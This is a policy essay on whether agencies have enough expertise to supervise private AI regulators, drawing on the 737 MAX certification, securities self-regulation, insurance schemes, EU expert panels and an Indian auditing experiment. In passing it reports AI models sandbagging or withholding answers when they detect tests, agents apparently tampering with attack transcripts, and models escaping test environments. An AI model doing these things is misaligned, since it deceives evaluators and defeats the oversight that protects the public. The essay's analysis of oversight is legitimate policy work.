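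The guide's example is a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe. If contractors prepare one, the company must be able to tell whether they have used a suitable method and the right data and assumptions. It must understand the limits of their analysis, challenge it where necessary, and itself present the argument to the regulator. But its staff don't necessarily need to be able to do the detailed analysis. This supports the advocates of delegation, because the guide distinguishes judging expert work from doing it, even in an industry where mistakes can be catastrophic.

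ONR expects a company that contracts out major parts of its technical work to consider how its own capability, including its ability to judge that work, might decline, and to plan for losing a contractor whose knowledge is scarce. It regards directly employing competent staff as generally the safest way to keep that capability. It adds that decisions about contractors contributed directly to several accidents, including the Buncefield oil depot explosion in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010.

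A supervising agency would find it harder to be an intelligent customer, because the developer, not the agency, chooses and pays the private regulator. The agency therefore can't specify each job or withhold the fee for poor work. Nuclear companies also have inspectors who ask them why they chose a particular contractor and how they judged its work. Nobody has proposed a comparable inspector for the agencies that would supervise AI regulators.

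### How the FAA lost track of the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions. A fault in a single sensor could set it off, and most pilots did not know it existed.

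The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX as safe in March 2017, but Boeing's own employees had done most of the certification work. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers' engineers for more than 50 years. It did so because the engineers knew their own products and the agency had too few staff to check everything. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency.

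In 2005 the FAA created a programme that let it authorise whole companies rather than individuals. Boeing could now choose and manage its own delegates, about 1,500 people, who went through Boeing managers and advisers to reach the FAA's experts. One purpose of this arrangement was to reduce the number of questions those experts received. This saved the FAA time, but its engineers had probably learned about new designs partly by answering such questions.

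The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. There were more than 60 delegates for each FAA engineer. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, but later delegated that too.

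Boeing designed MCAS for extreme manoeuvres, then extended it to slower, normal flight. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA's test pilots knew about the change in the summer of 2016. Boeing also mentioned it to other FAA staff but played down its importance. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify the new model's significant features, and Boeing did not list MCAS. The FAA's engineers did not fully understand the software until after the Lion Air crash. They began asking detailed questions in January 2019, and their report was still with FAA managers when the second plane crashed.

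More engineers might not have been enough, because the FAA's own report concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test and had no legal duty to do so. In 2016 one of Boeing's delegates raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but only inside the company.

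### What the inquiries found

In June 2019 the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification of the 737 MAX's flight control system, and they reported in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's plans for MCAS because it knew too little about what the software did and had only "limited involvement". The panel also found that FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess compliance "due to lack of involvement".

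This is strong official support for the critics of outsourcing, but it doesn't show that the FAA's engineers had lost their general skills. The panel thought the engineers would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the plane's other controls if they had known all its details. They lacked knowledge of one system, and an agency can gain that knowledge in months if the manufacturer cooperates, whereas training an engineer takes years.

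The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process but still ended up with "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. It also found that Boeing's delegates were not independent enough. The same office had reported in 2015 that the problems FAA staff found when overseeing delegates were often minor, such as paperwork errors.

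The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example on protecting the 787 from lightning. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 43% of those who replied did not think the agency delegated certification work appropriately. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and the unhappiest may have been the most likely to reply.

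A committee that the transport secretary appointed after the crashes, however, concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should continue to delegate. The safety record supported this view. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, and from 2010 to 2018 American airlines flew more than ten million flights a year with only one passenger death in the whole period. But most of those flights were on older designs, so they provided no evidence about MCAS. The record shows that flying can be very safe under heavy delegation when engineers understand the technology well. It is weaker evidence about new features, which make up almost all of a frontier model.

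### Taking the work back

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must approve each new delegate, and it may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The Act also provided for more technical staff and ordered an expert review of the delegation programme.

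The expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's delegates were unclear about their role and feared retaliation if they spoke up, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) records that the agency accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. That October, the Department of Transportation OIG (2024) found that weaknesses in the FAA's own processes still limited its ability to find and fix problems in Boeing's factories.

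Meanwhile, the FAA had stopped letting Boeing's delegates issue the airworthiness certificate that every new plane needs before delivery, and was issuing all of them itself.

| Date | What the FAA did |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Took over airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX planes |
| 2022 | Took over certificates for the 787 because of production faults |
| January 2024 | Limited MAX production to 38 planes a month after a panel blew off one in flight |
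| May 2025 | Renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years |
| September 2025 | Let Boeing issue some certificates again, in alternate weeks |
| July 2026 | Returned all MAX and 787 certificates to Boeing |

The FAA (2025) said sharing certification with Boeing would free its inspectors to watch the production process more closely. After eight months of comparing results, the FAA (2026) found that its inspectors and Boeing's delegates reported production faults at similar levels. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA had by then gradually raised the production limit to 47 planes a month.

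Alternating weeks was a large recheck, and the FAA could do it only because its inspectors knew how to issue the certificates themselves. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and may have been especially careful during them. The certificates confirm only that a finished plane is safe and matches its approved design, so they would not have revealed a flaw in the design itself, such as the one in MCAS.

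The FAA now does more of the design work too. The FAA (2026) said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and safety assessments when it approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the plane, in August 2026. Approval had taken almost a decade. The FAA's recovery suggests that an agency can reverse the damage from delegation if it still employs people who can do the work. An AI agency that had always relied on private regulators would have no such people.

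### Whom the examiners work for

The main difference between the FAA's system and a regulatory market is that Boeing's delegates worked for the company they were certifying. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to form an independent sector, and present this as an improvement on self-regulation. A developer could switch regulators, but it couldn't fire an examiner or deny one a promotion.

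Independence would probably have helped with MCAS, because an outside regulator that shared the delegate's concerns in 2016 would have had less reason to keep them inside Boeing. But an outsider might not have discovered the problem, since the delegate knew the design as an insider and Boeing would still have had commercial reasons to play down the software. Independence also would not have made the FAA's engineers more involved. A supervising agency that reads only a private regulator's summaries could know as little about a frontier model as the FAA knew about MCAS, even if the regulator was honest.

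### From the shotgun behind the door to daily supervision

American securities regulation developed in the opposite direction. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Congress later extended self-regulation to shares traded outside the exchanges, which led to the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the predecessor of FINRA.

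After self-regulation had repeatedly fallen short, Congress greatly expanded the SEC's power in 1975. Many more of the private bodies' rules now needed the SEC's approval, and it could review more of their disciplinary decisions, change their rules and enforce federal law directly. The private bodies still did most of the daily work, but the SEC's staff now had to consider how a proposed rule would affect the market. The law does not let them evaluate credit rating agencies' methods in this way.

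Despite these powers, two outside economists with the right skills found evidence of a problem in share price data before the SEC did. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, a market that the NASD ran. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC censured the NASD in 1996 for failing to police its dealers.

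Delegation therefore doesn't inevitably make the government more distant. The SEC became more involved after failures, while the FAA delegated more during a long period without serious accidents in the United States. An agency supervising AI regulators might also delegate more if nothing went visibly wrong for several years. A quiet period is weak evidence of safety from rare catastrophes, but it would still leave the agency's technical staff vulnerable to budget cuts.

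### The constitutional limit on private power

The US Constitution also limits how far the government can withdraw, since Congress generally can't give a private body power to coerce others and then leave it unsupervised. The Cato Institute explains that courts have allowed private bodies to help regulate as long as those bodies remain subordinate to public officials who have the final say. A private body needs more supervision when it has more power over people who never agreed to its authority.

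FINRA's power to expel firms has tested this rule. A brokerage can hardly stay in the securities business once FINRA expels it. Alpine Securities sued when FINRA tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The ruling was preliminary, based on what the court thought Alpine was likely to prove.

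A private regulator that could keep a frontier model off the market would have similar power over a developer. Suppose it refused to approve a model because its testers had obtained dangerous biological information from the model, and the developer replied that the information was already in textbooks. If the rule in Alpine applied, the supervising agency would have to decide who was right before the refusal took effect. Its specialists would have to reach their own conclusion quickly, since the developer would be losing money every week.

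The Cato Institute sees a dilemma here. Weak supervision leaves public power in private hands, but strong supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that the private body was supposed to avoid. It would leave research, testing and auditing to competing private bodies. Fines, suspensions and compulsory disclosure would stay with a public agency, or take effect only after that agency had promptly reviewed them. (It would also divide the supervision among existing sector agencies.)

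However, the constitutional rule requires officials to have authority, not necessarily knowledge. In November 2022 another appeals court struck down the law behind a private regulator of horse racing because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the regulator's rules. Congress gave the commission that power the following month. This made the regulator more clearly subordinate, but it didn't give the commission, a consumer protection agency, any more knowledge of horse racing. An AI agency could likewise have the legal right to overrule a private regulator without knowing when it should.

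The rule requires less supervision of voluntary schemes. California can probably supervise its IVOs lightly without breaking the rule, because they can't fine a developer or block a model. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, which can impose requirements and collect fines, would need much closer supervision. Other countries have different constitutions, but their citizens may still want someone they can vote out to be responsible for such decisions.

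### How supervision can teach

Proponents of regulatory markets can reply that an agency may learn from the organisations it supervises. ONR expects a company building its first nuclear power station to learn from the reactor's designer, which at the start knows far more about the reactor. The company must have a plan for acquiring that knowledge, so that its own capability grows and the designer's role shrinks as the project moves from planning to operation. Delegation then narrows the gap in knowledge, because the company treats learning as part of what it is buying.

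A supervising agency could similarly require private regulators to let its staff watch tests, take part in some of them and question the people who ran them. If it supervised several regulators, it could also see how different teams approach the same problem, which no single developer could show it.

Private regulators could also train people for the agency to hire. If five of them each employed 40 testers and 15% of the testers left every year, 30 experienced testers would be looking for other work annually. An agency with 20 specialists and the same turnover would need to recruit only three. Many people with comparable experience now work for the developers, so a larger profession outside those companies would be a gain. The agency would still have to offer salaries that some of the 30 would accept and protect itself from examiners who hoped to return to their former employers.

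A government does not automatically learn from the people it delegates to. The FAA had highly informed delegates at Boeing, but the agency's own engineers had too little contact with them to learn enough.

### Britain's public testers

Some governments have already learned to test frontier models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the sandbagging test with outside collaborators, also examines developers' models, sometimes before release. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The same year, the UK institute released Inspect, free software for running such tests.

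Public employees chose what to look for, tested some of the most capable models of the time and judged the results. A supervising agency would need the same skills to recheck a private regulator's assessment.

Testing models also keeps the testers' knowledge current. For example, a model's written reasoning doesn't always include everything that affected its answer. If a private regulator reported that the reasoning contained nothing suspicious, a reviewer who had never tested such a model might accept the report, while one who regularly tested new models would be more likely to ask what else the regulator had checked.

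The institute's work makes regulatory markets more feasible. Weil's objection is strongest against a government that can't recognise bad testing, and Britain evidently employs people who can. But their expertise also weakens the case for outsourcing. Hadfield and Clark argue that the new tools AI regulation needs are "unlikely to be built in the public sector", and the institute has built some of them. If the institute can test frontier models directly, the British government has less reason to license a private company to do so and then check that company's work.

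Outsourcing could still make sense where there is too much work for a public institute, such as checking thousands of hiring systems every year rather than testing a few frontier models. The institute also doesn't regulate the models it tests, and relies largely on developers' cooperation to get access to them. In a regulatory market, the government could use the institute's expertise to judge private regulators, which would deal with most of the developers.

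But the market might also take that expertise away. If Britain required developers to buy oversight, the new private regulators would probably try to recruit the institute's staff first, and could pay them more. The institute would be more likely to keep its staff if it still tested the most capable models itself, since many probably joined the institute to do that work.

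## Designs meant to reduce the expertise government needs

If private regulators are likely to hire away a government's best testers, it makes sense to look for a design in which the government needs fewer testers. Three kinds of proposal might help by handing some of the supervising agency's judgements to somebody else, and a fourth by giving private regulators less reason to be lenient.

| Design | Judgement the agency gives up | Who makes it | What keeps them honest | What the government still has to know |
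|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory liability insurance | How risky a developer is | The developer's insurer | Its own money, up to the limit of its capital | How much cover to require, and how to oversee catastrophic risks |
| Supervision by existing sector agencies | Whether a result is dangerous in a particular field | Cybersecurity, health and other agencies | Political accountability and a shared minimum standard | How AI models behave |
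| Pooled or borrowed experts | Technical questions beyond its own staff | A panel, a clearinghouse or a foreign agency | Rules on conflicts of interest, and reputation | When to ask, and whether to believe the answer |
| Public assignment of private regulators | None | Private regulators, as before | Fees that don't depend on pleasing the developer | How to tell good work from bad |

### Making the insurer the verifier

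Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which pays for harm they are legally responsible for causing to others. The insurer would replace the paid verifier. It could hire the same specialists as an IVO or pay an outside firm for the assessment, and it could refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a problem. A lenient insurer would still attract clients, but it would pay out more in claims. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed ordinary rules of conduct. In Weil's view, neither task requires officials to judge which models are safe.

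Insurers have done this kind of work before. Fire insurers backed the electrical testing bureau, founded in 1894, that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they had to pay for fires caused by faulty wiring. Insurers also covered satellites and nuclear reactors before anyone had a record of losses. An insurer can charge more when a risk is hard to assess, which gives a developer a financial reason to make its models easier to examine. This is an advantage over licensing because the developer pays for the uncertainty and no official has to resolve it.

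To see how far the incentive extends, suppose that each year a developer has a 2% chance of causing an ordinary accident, such as its agents damaging another company's systems, and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its insurer has $20 billion to pay claims.

| Event | Damage | Average damage per year | Average insurance payout per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | $500 million | $10 million | $10 million |
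| Catastrophe | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $20 million |

Leaving out expenses and profit, the premium would be $30 million a year, about 3% of the average harm.

Insurance premiums work well for ordinary accidents. Suppose a developer with poor containment has a 2% chance each year of an accident costing $500 million. Better containment would halve that chance and save the developer $5 million a year in premiums. An insurer that missed the poor containment and charged for a 1% chance would lose an average of $5 million a year. Nobody in government would need to understand containment. However, the insurer might take a long time to notice its mistake, because it has about an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim. Meanwhile, its low price would attract more clients.

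The premium gives the developer far too little incentive to prevent the catastrophe, even if the insurer judges the risk perfectly. A precaution that halved the chance of a catastrophe would prevent $500 million of harm in an average year but reduce the premium by only $10 million. If the precaution cost $50 million a year, the developer would lose money by adopting it. Weil replies that the same measures, such as tighter security and closer monitoring of AI agents, reduce the risk of both catastrophes and ordinary accidents. That is probably true of many precautions, but even if the $50 million precaution also prevented every ordinary accident, it would save only $20 million in premiums. Safeguards against biological misuse may prevent hardly any ordinary claims.

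Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor in a catastrophe too large for it to cover. The proposal therefore requires insurers to disclose their risk assessments, holds them liable for false ones, and keeps targeted public oversight of extreme risks. But recognising a false assessment of a frontier model takes much the same skill as recognising a lax IVO, so Weil's objection to licensing also applies to this part of the insurance scheme.

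### The sums a government would have to set

Even setting the minimum amount of cover requires an estimate of risk. If the law in the example required only $1 billion of cover, the possible catastrophe would add $1 million to the premium instead of $20 million. To decide whether the higher requirement was worth its cost, legislators would need some idea of how likely and how large the worst accidents might be.

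Officials could avoid calculating how much insurance to require by setting the amount at the most that insurers will sell. Congress did roughly this for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers offered $60 million per reactor, operators of large reactors had to buy it, and the government promised up to $500 million more. An amount set this way reflects how much insurers are willing to risk, which may have little to do with the danger. The United States also never relied on insurers alone to keep reactors safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and stations its own inspectors at the plants.

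Checking an insurer's solvency can also require knowledge of AI. Suppose one insurer covers five developers for up to $20 billion each and holds $25 billion. If the developers' accidents are unrelated, the insurer will almost never face two maximum claims in the same year. If a single attack can defeat all five developers' safeguards, the insurer could owe $100 billion at once. A supervisor can't decide how much capital the insurer needs without knowing which case is more realistic.

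A company can misjudge a rare disaster even when its own money is at stake. Before 2008, the insurance company AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities and badly underestimated how many of them would lose value together. The American government committed about $180 billion to rescuing it. The case doesn't show that ordinary insurance supervision fails, because AIG sold this protection through a unit that largely escaped such supervision.

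Weil suggests that when one frontier developer causes a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover, all frontier developers should contribute, as owners of nuclear reactors do. This would give developers, who understand one another's work, a reason to watch their competitors. The government could cover a further layer of losses, as it does for terrorism under a law that limits total payouts to $100 billion a year. Weil notes that Congress could choose a higher limit. The worst cases would require a much higher one, since Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, 160 times the current limit.

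Weil would also have courts award punitive damages after near-misses, in proportion to the catastrophe the developer nearly caused. This could correct the weak incentive in the example without waiting for a disaster. But it would shift some of the need for expertise from agencies to courts, because a judge or jury would have to estimate how close a model had come to causing a disaster, probably after hearing experts who disagreed.

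### Supervisors who already know a field

The Cato Institute wants several specialised private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already works in the relevant field. A body that evaluates cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The agencies would set minimum requirements, compare evaluators and intervene when one repeatedly missed serious risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would keep all of them informed about technical progress. It would also decide which models are capable enough to fall under the rules and set a minimum standard of evaluation for every field.

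Hadfield and Clark give a reason to expect this to work in established industries. They argue that the people who make medical devices, and the officials who evaluate them, are among the first to see how AI disrupts the existing rules, and they know what those rules are meant to achieve. American experience with medical AI is encouraging. By 2025 the Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, such as software that finds signs of disease in scans. Most of these devices have one narrow purpose, so the agency can compare their results with patients' diagnoses.

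Expertise in a field is less useful for supervising tests of a general-purpose model. A government biologist can judge whether what a model revealed about making a toxin would help an amateur, but probably can't judge whether a better method of attacking the model's safeguards would have extracted more, or whether the model withheld information because it detected a test. The private regulator could miss either problem even if every biological statement in its report was correct.

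Knowledge of cybersecurity probably carries over better. It is clear whether a model got into a test network, and an experienced security tester can say how hard the network was to enter. Security analysts are also used to intruders who alter records to hide what they have done, so they might have suspected that OpenAI's agents had tampered with some transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. They would still have to learn why an AI agent might do this and what traces it leaves.

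No existing agency has comparable experience of AI systems that escape human control. The Cato Institute lists this among the dangers of frontier models but doesn't name an agency to supervise it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be the obvious candidate. It would then supervise this danger, define the most capable models and set the minimum evaluation, so it would make most of the decisions that depend on understanding AI. The sector agencies would reduce its workload, but it would still have to be a highly expert public body.

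Splitting the work could also increase the total number of AI specialists the government needs. For illustration, four agencies might need six each, or 24 in total, while a single agency might manage with 15 who moved between subjects. All four would recruit from the same small pool. Developers might also try to bring their models under the most lenient agency, a danger the Cato Institute acknowledges and would limit through the common minimum standard. The design therefore suits medical or financial software much better than models that can be used in every field.

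### Europe's panel of experts

The European Union has tried pooling experts. In June 2026 it appointed a scientific panel of 60 people to help the Commission's AI Office enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel's members have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and AI's effects on society. They serve for two years and can be reappointed.

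Besides answering questions, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if a simple majority suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The alert allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and require changes. A third of the members can also request information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse to pass on the request. These powers help where ordinary advisers can't, because an agency that doesn't understand a new danger may never think to ask about it.

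The experts must be independent of AI developers, publish their interests and take instructions from nobody. At least 80% must come from the EU and associated countries such as Norway, which leaves at most 12 places for everyone else. Each of these European countries must have at least one expert on the panel, and none may have more than three. These quotas make the panel more legitimate across Europe, but they limit how many members it can take from the United States and Britain, which have much of the experience in testing frontier models.

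The panel's 60 experts provide much less labour than 60 employees. If each gave two days a month, they would supply 1,440 days of work a year, about as much as six or seven full-time staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's own evaluation unit had 36 staff when it gained the power to demand access to frontier models in August. On these assumptions, the panel would add less than a fifth to the unit's working time, but much more to the range of subjects the office could understand.

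The scientific panel's early work suggests that such help is most useful for deciding what to ask companies. The panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the questions covered every such breach, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had since changed. An expert may need only an hour to think of a question that generalists would miss. Checking whether the answer is complete can take much longer, as it did in METR's inquiry at OpenAI. In November the panel was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations, biological risks and other subjects. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was also facing criticism over the pace and resourcing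 of its enforcement.

The panel helps a public body regulate developers directly, so it doesn't yet test whether such experts could supervise private regulators. But the AI Office is also working on a system to score the outside organisations that evaluate the riskiest general-purpose models for their developers. It would score their qualifications and their financial and managerial independence from the developer. The office presented its proposal in July to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It chose the organisations partly for their experience evaluating such models, so some may later be scored under criteria they helped to shape. Because the office has its own testers, it has a better chance of noticing self-interested advice than California's administrators have.

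### A national clearinghouse

American states could share one capable group of reviewers at a national body instead of each maintaining a weaker one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from participating companies and assign an auditor to each audit. A state such as Connecticut could then accept the clearinghouse's accreditation without needing its own specialists to judge an applicant's methods.

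The expertise would still have to exist inside the clearinghouse. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* makes a similar proposal, in which an independent nonprofit would administer a shared fund. The fund would set requirements for assessors, such as a record of red-teaming and strong internal security. It would also list approved evaluation methods and update them as AI changed. These are the hardest decisions in licensing a private regulator. Pooling expertise means that fewer bodies have to make them well, but a mistake by the central body would affect everyone who relied on it.

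The Federation of American Scientists wants the clearinghouse partly because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and it expects more partisan influence over them. That is a reason to spread technical work among accredited auditors, but a federal clearinghouse could come under the same influence. Its fees are also voluntary, so a developer that expected an unfavourable audit could decline to take part, and the clearinghouse might hesitate to upset the companies that fund it.

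*Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), recommended that the federal government learn to conduct evaluations itself as a backstop to independent auditors. A clearinghouse with its own evaluators could investigate when two auditors disagreed or when an auditor's conclusions seemed implausible. Without them, it could do little more than compare the auditors' reports.

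### Relying on another country's licences

A country that accepts another's licences needs less expertise than one that shares a panel, because it may not have to examine applicants at all. Hadfield and Clark point out that the country would keep the right to change its mind later, which it might lose under a treaty that fixed common rules. It could also ask for the data a private regulator had collected elsewhere.

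A foreign licence shows only that the private regulator meets the foreign country's targets. If a private regulator has shown that its methods keep facial recognition accurate for the main ethnic groups in one country, a second country with a different population would still have to check whether the result held there. It could test the software on a representative sample of its own people, which takes some statistical skill but much less knowledge of AI than devising the methods. For biological misuse, the two countries' targets would be nearly the same, so a foreign licence would be more useful.

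A country that relies on another country's regulator can inherit that regulator's mistakes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relied heavily on the FAA's certification when it accepted the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, so the FAA's ignorance of the MCAS software affected Europe too. After the two crashes, EASA did its own review and test flights and let the plane return to service in January 2021, two months after the FAA. It could do this because it already certified Airbus planes and employed people who understood flight controls. A country without such engineers would have had to choose which foreign agency to believe.

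### Assigning the private regulators

Any agency, expert or not, has less to detect if private regulators gain little from leniency. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter on how outside evaluators should work inside frontier AI companies. Under its conditions, an evaluator should not belong to such a company, do other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on the findings. Companies should also host several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Those disagreements would help an agency see where to look. But the companies would still choose the evaluators, so an evaluator that wanted to be invited back would have a reason to be lenient.

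If the government assigned private regulators to AI companies, the companies could not choose their own. In May 2010, after the financial crisis, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a similar design for credit ratings, in which a board would assign a rating agency to each new security built from pooled loans so that banks could no longer shop for a generous rating. The final law told the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never put it into practice.

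Stronger evidence comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Heavily polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in their waste water and smoke. Auditors needed qualified staff and a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could remove dishonest ones. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that auditors often skipped the measurements.

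The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Rechecks | Almost none | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings without warning |
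| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system reduced this false reporting by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them. The improvement therefore came mainly from changed incentives rather than better auditors. Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

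Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much random assignment achieved by itself. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when payment for accuracy began. This suggests the payments mattered, though the researchers did not randomise their timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little would still skip the tests, and an auditor who expected no recheck could still take a bribe.

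The government still needed skilled rechecks in Gujarat. The engineering colleges were experienced in measuring pollution and used the same standard procedures as the auditors. Once they had taken a second reading from the same pipe or chimney, anyone could calculate the difference. But two competent teams that attack the same AI model may find different weaknesses, and a reviewer would have to decide whether the difference showed carelessness. The trial is therefore strong evidence that public assignment can reduce dishonesty, but weaker evidence that it would help an agency that can't recognise good work.

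### How much skill assignment saves

The earlier inequality, g ≤ p(d − f)L, shows how much an agency could gain. In the original example, a private regulator gained $2 million by being lax (g) and risked a licence worth $20 million (L). Suppose public assignment reduced g to $400,000 by removing most of the reward for pleasing developers, while the agency's skill (d − f) stayed the same.

| Agency | Share it must recheck if developers choose | Share it must recheck under public assignment |
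|---|---|---|
| Skilled (d − f = 0.6) | About 17% | About 3% |
| Weak (d − f = 0.2) | 50% | 10% |
| Unable to tell lax work from sound (d − f = 0) | No share is enough | No share is enough |

The weak agency would also do less damage, because a strict regulator's expected loss from mistaken findings would fall from $2 million to $400,000. For work such as checking hiring software, this could let a government with few specialists supervise private regulators.

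Assigning private regulators to clients doesn't help an agency that can't tell lax work from sound, because a regulator on a flat fee still saves money by doing less. Assignment also doesn't improve a private regulator that is honest but incompetent, and may even protect it, since it would receive clients from the pool whether or not anyone respected its work. The agency could give more assignments to better regulators, as Gujarat paid more for accurate readings, but it would first have to determine which ones were better.

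Assigning clients to firms would also weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark want. If a firm can't win clients with a cheaper or quicker test, investors have less reason to pay to develop one. Rewarding firms that find faults others missed could restore some of the incentive, if the agency could judge whether the faults were real.

For frontier models, assignment would at least produce more second opinions. With five equally capable IVOs and an assessment of each developer every six months, a random draw would replace the previous IVO four times out of five. A weakness that one IVO overlooked or ignored might be found within a year, and the agency would have two reports to compare. But each IVO would return to the same developer only about once every two and a half years, too seldom to build the detailed knowledge that METR's staff are gaining inside Anthropic. Over time, every IVO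 would also learn the secrets of all five developers, so the theft of one IVO's files could expose them all.
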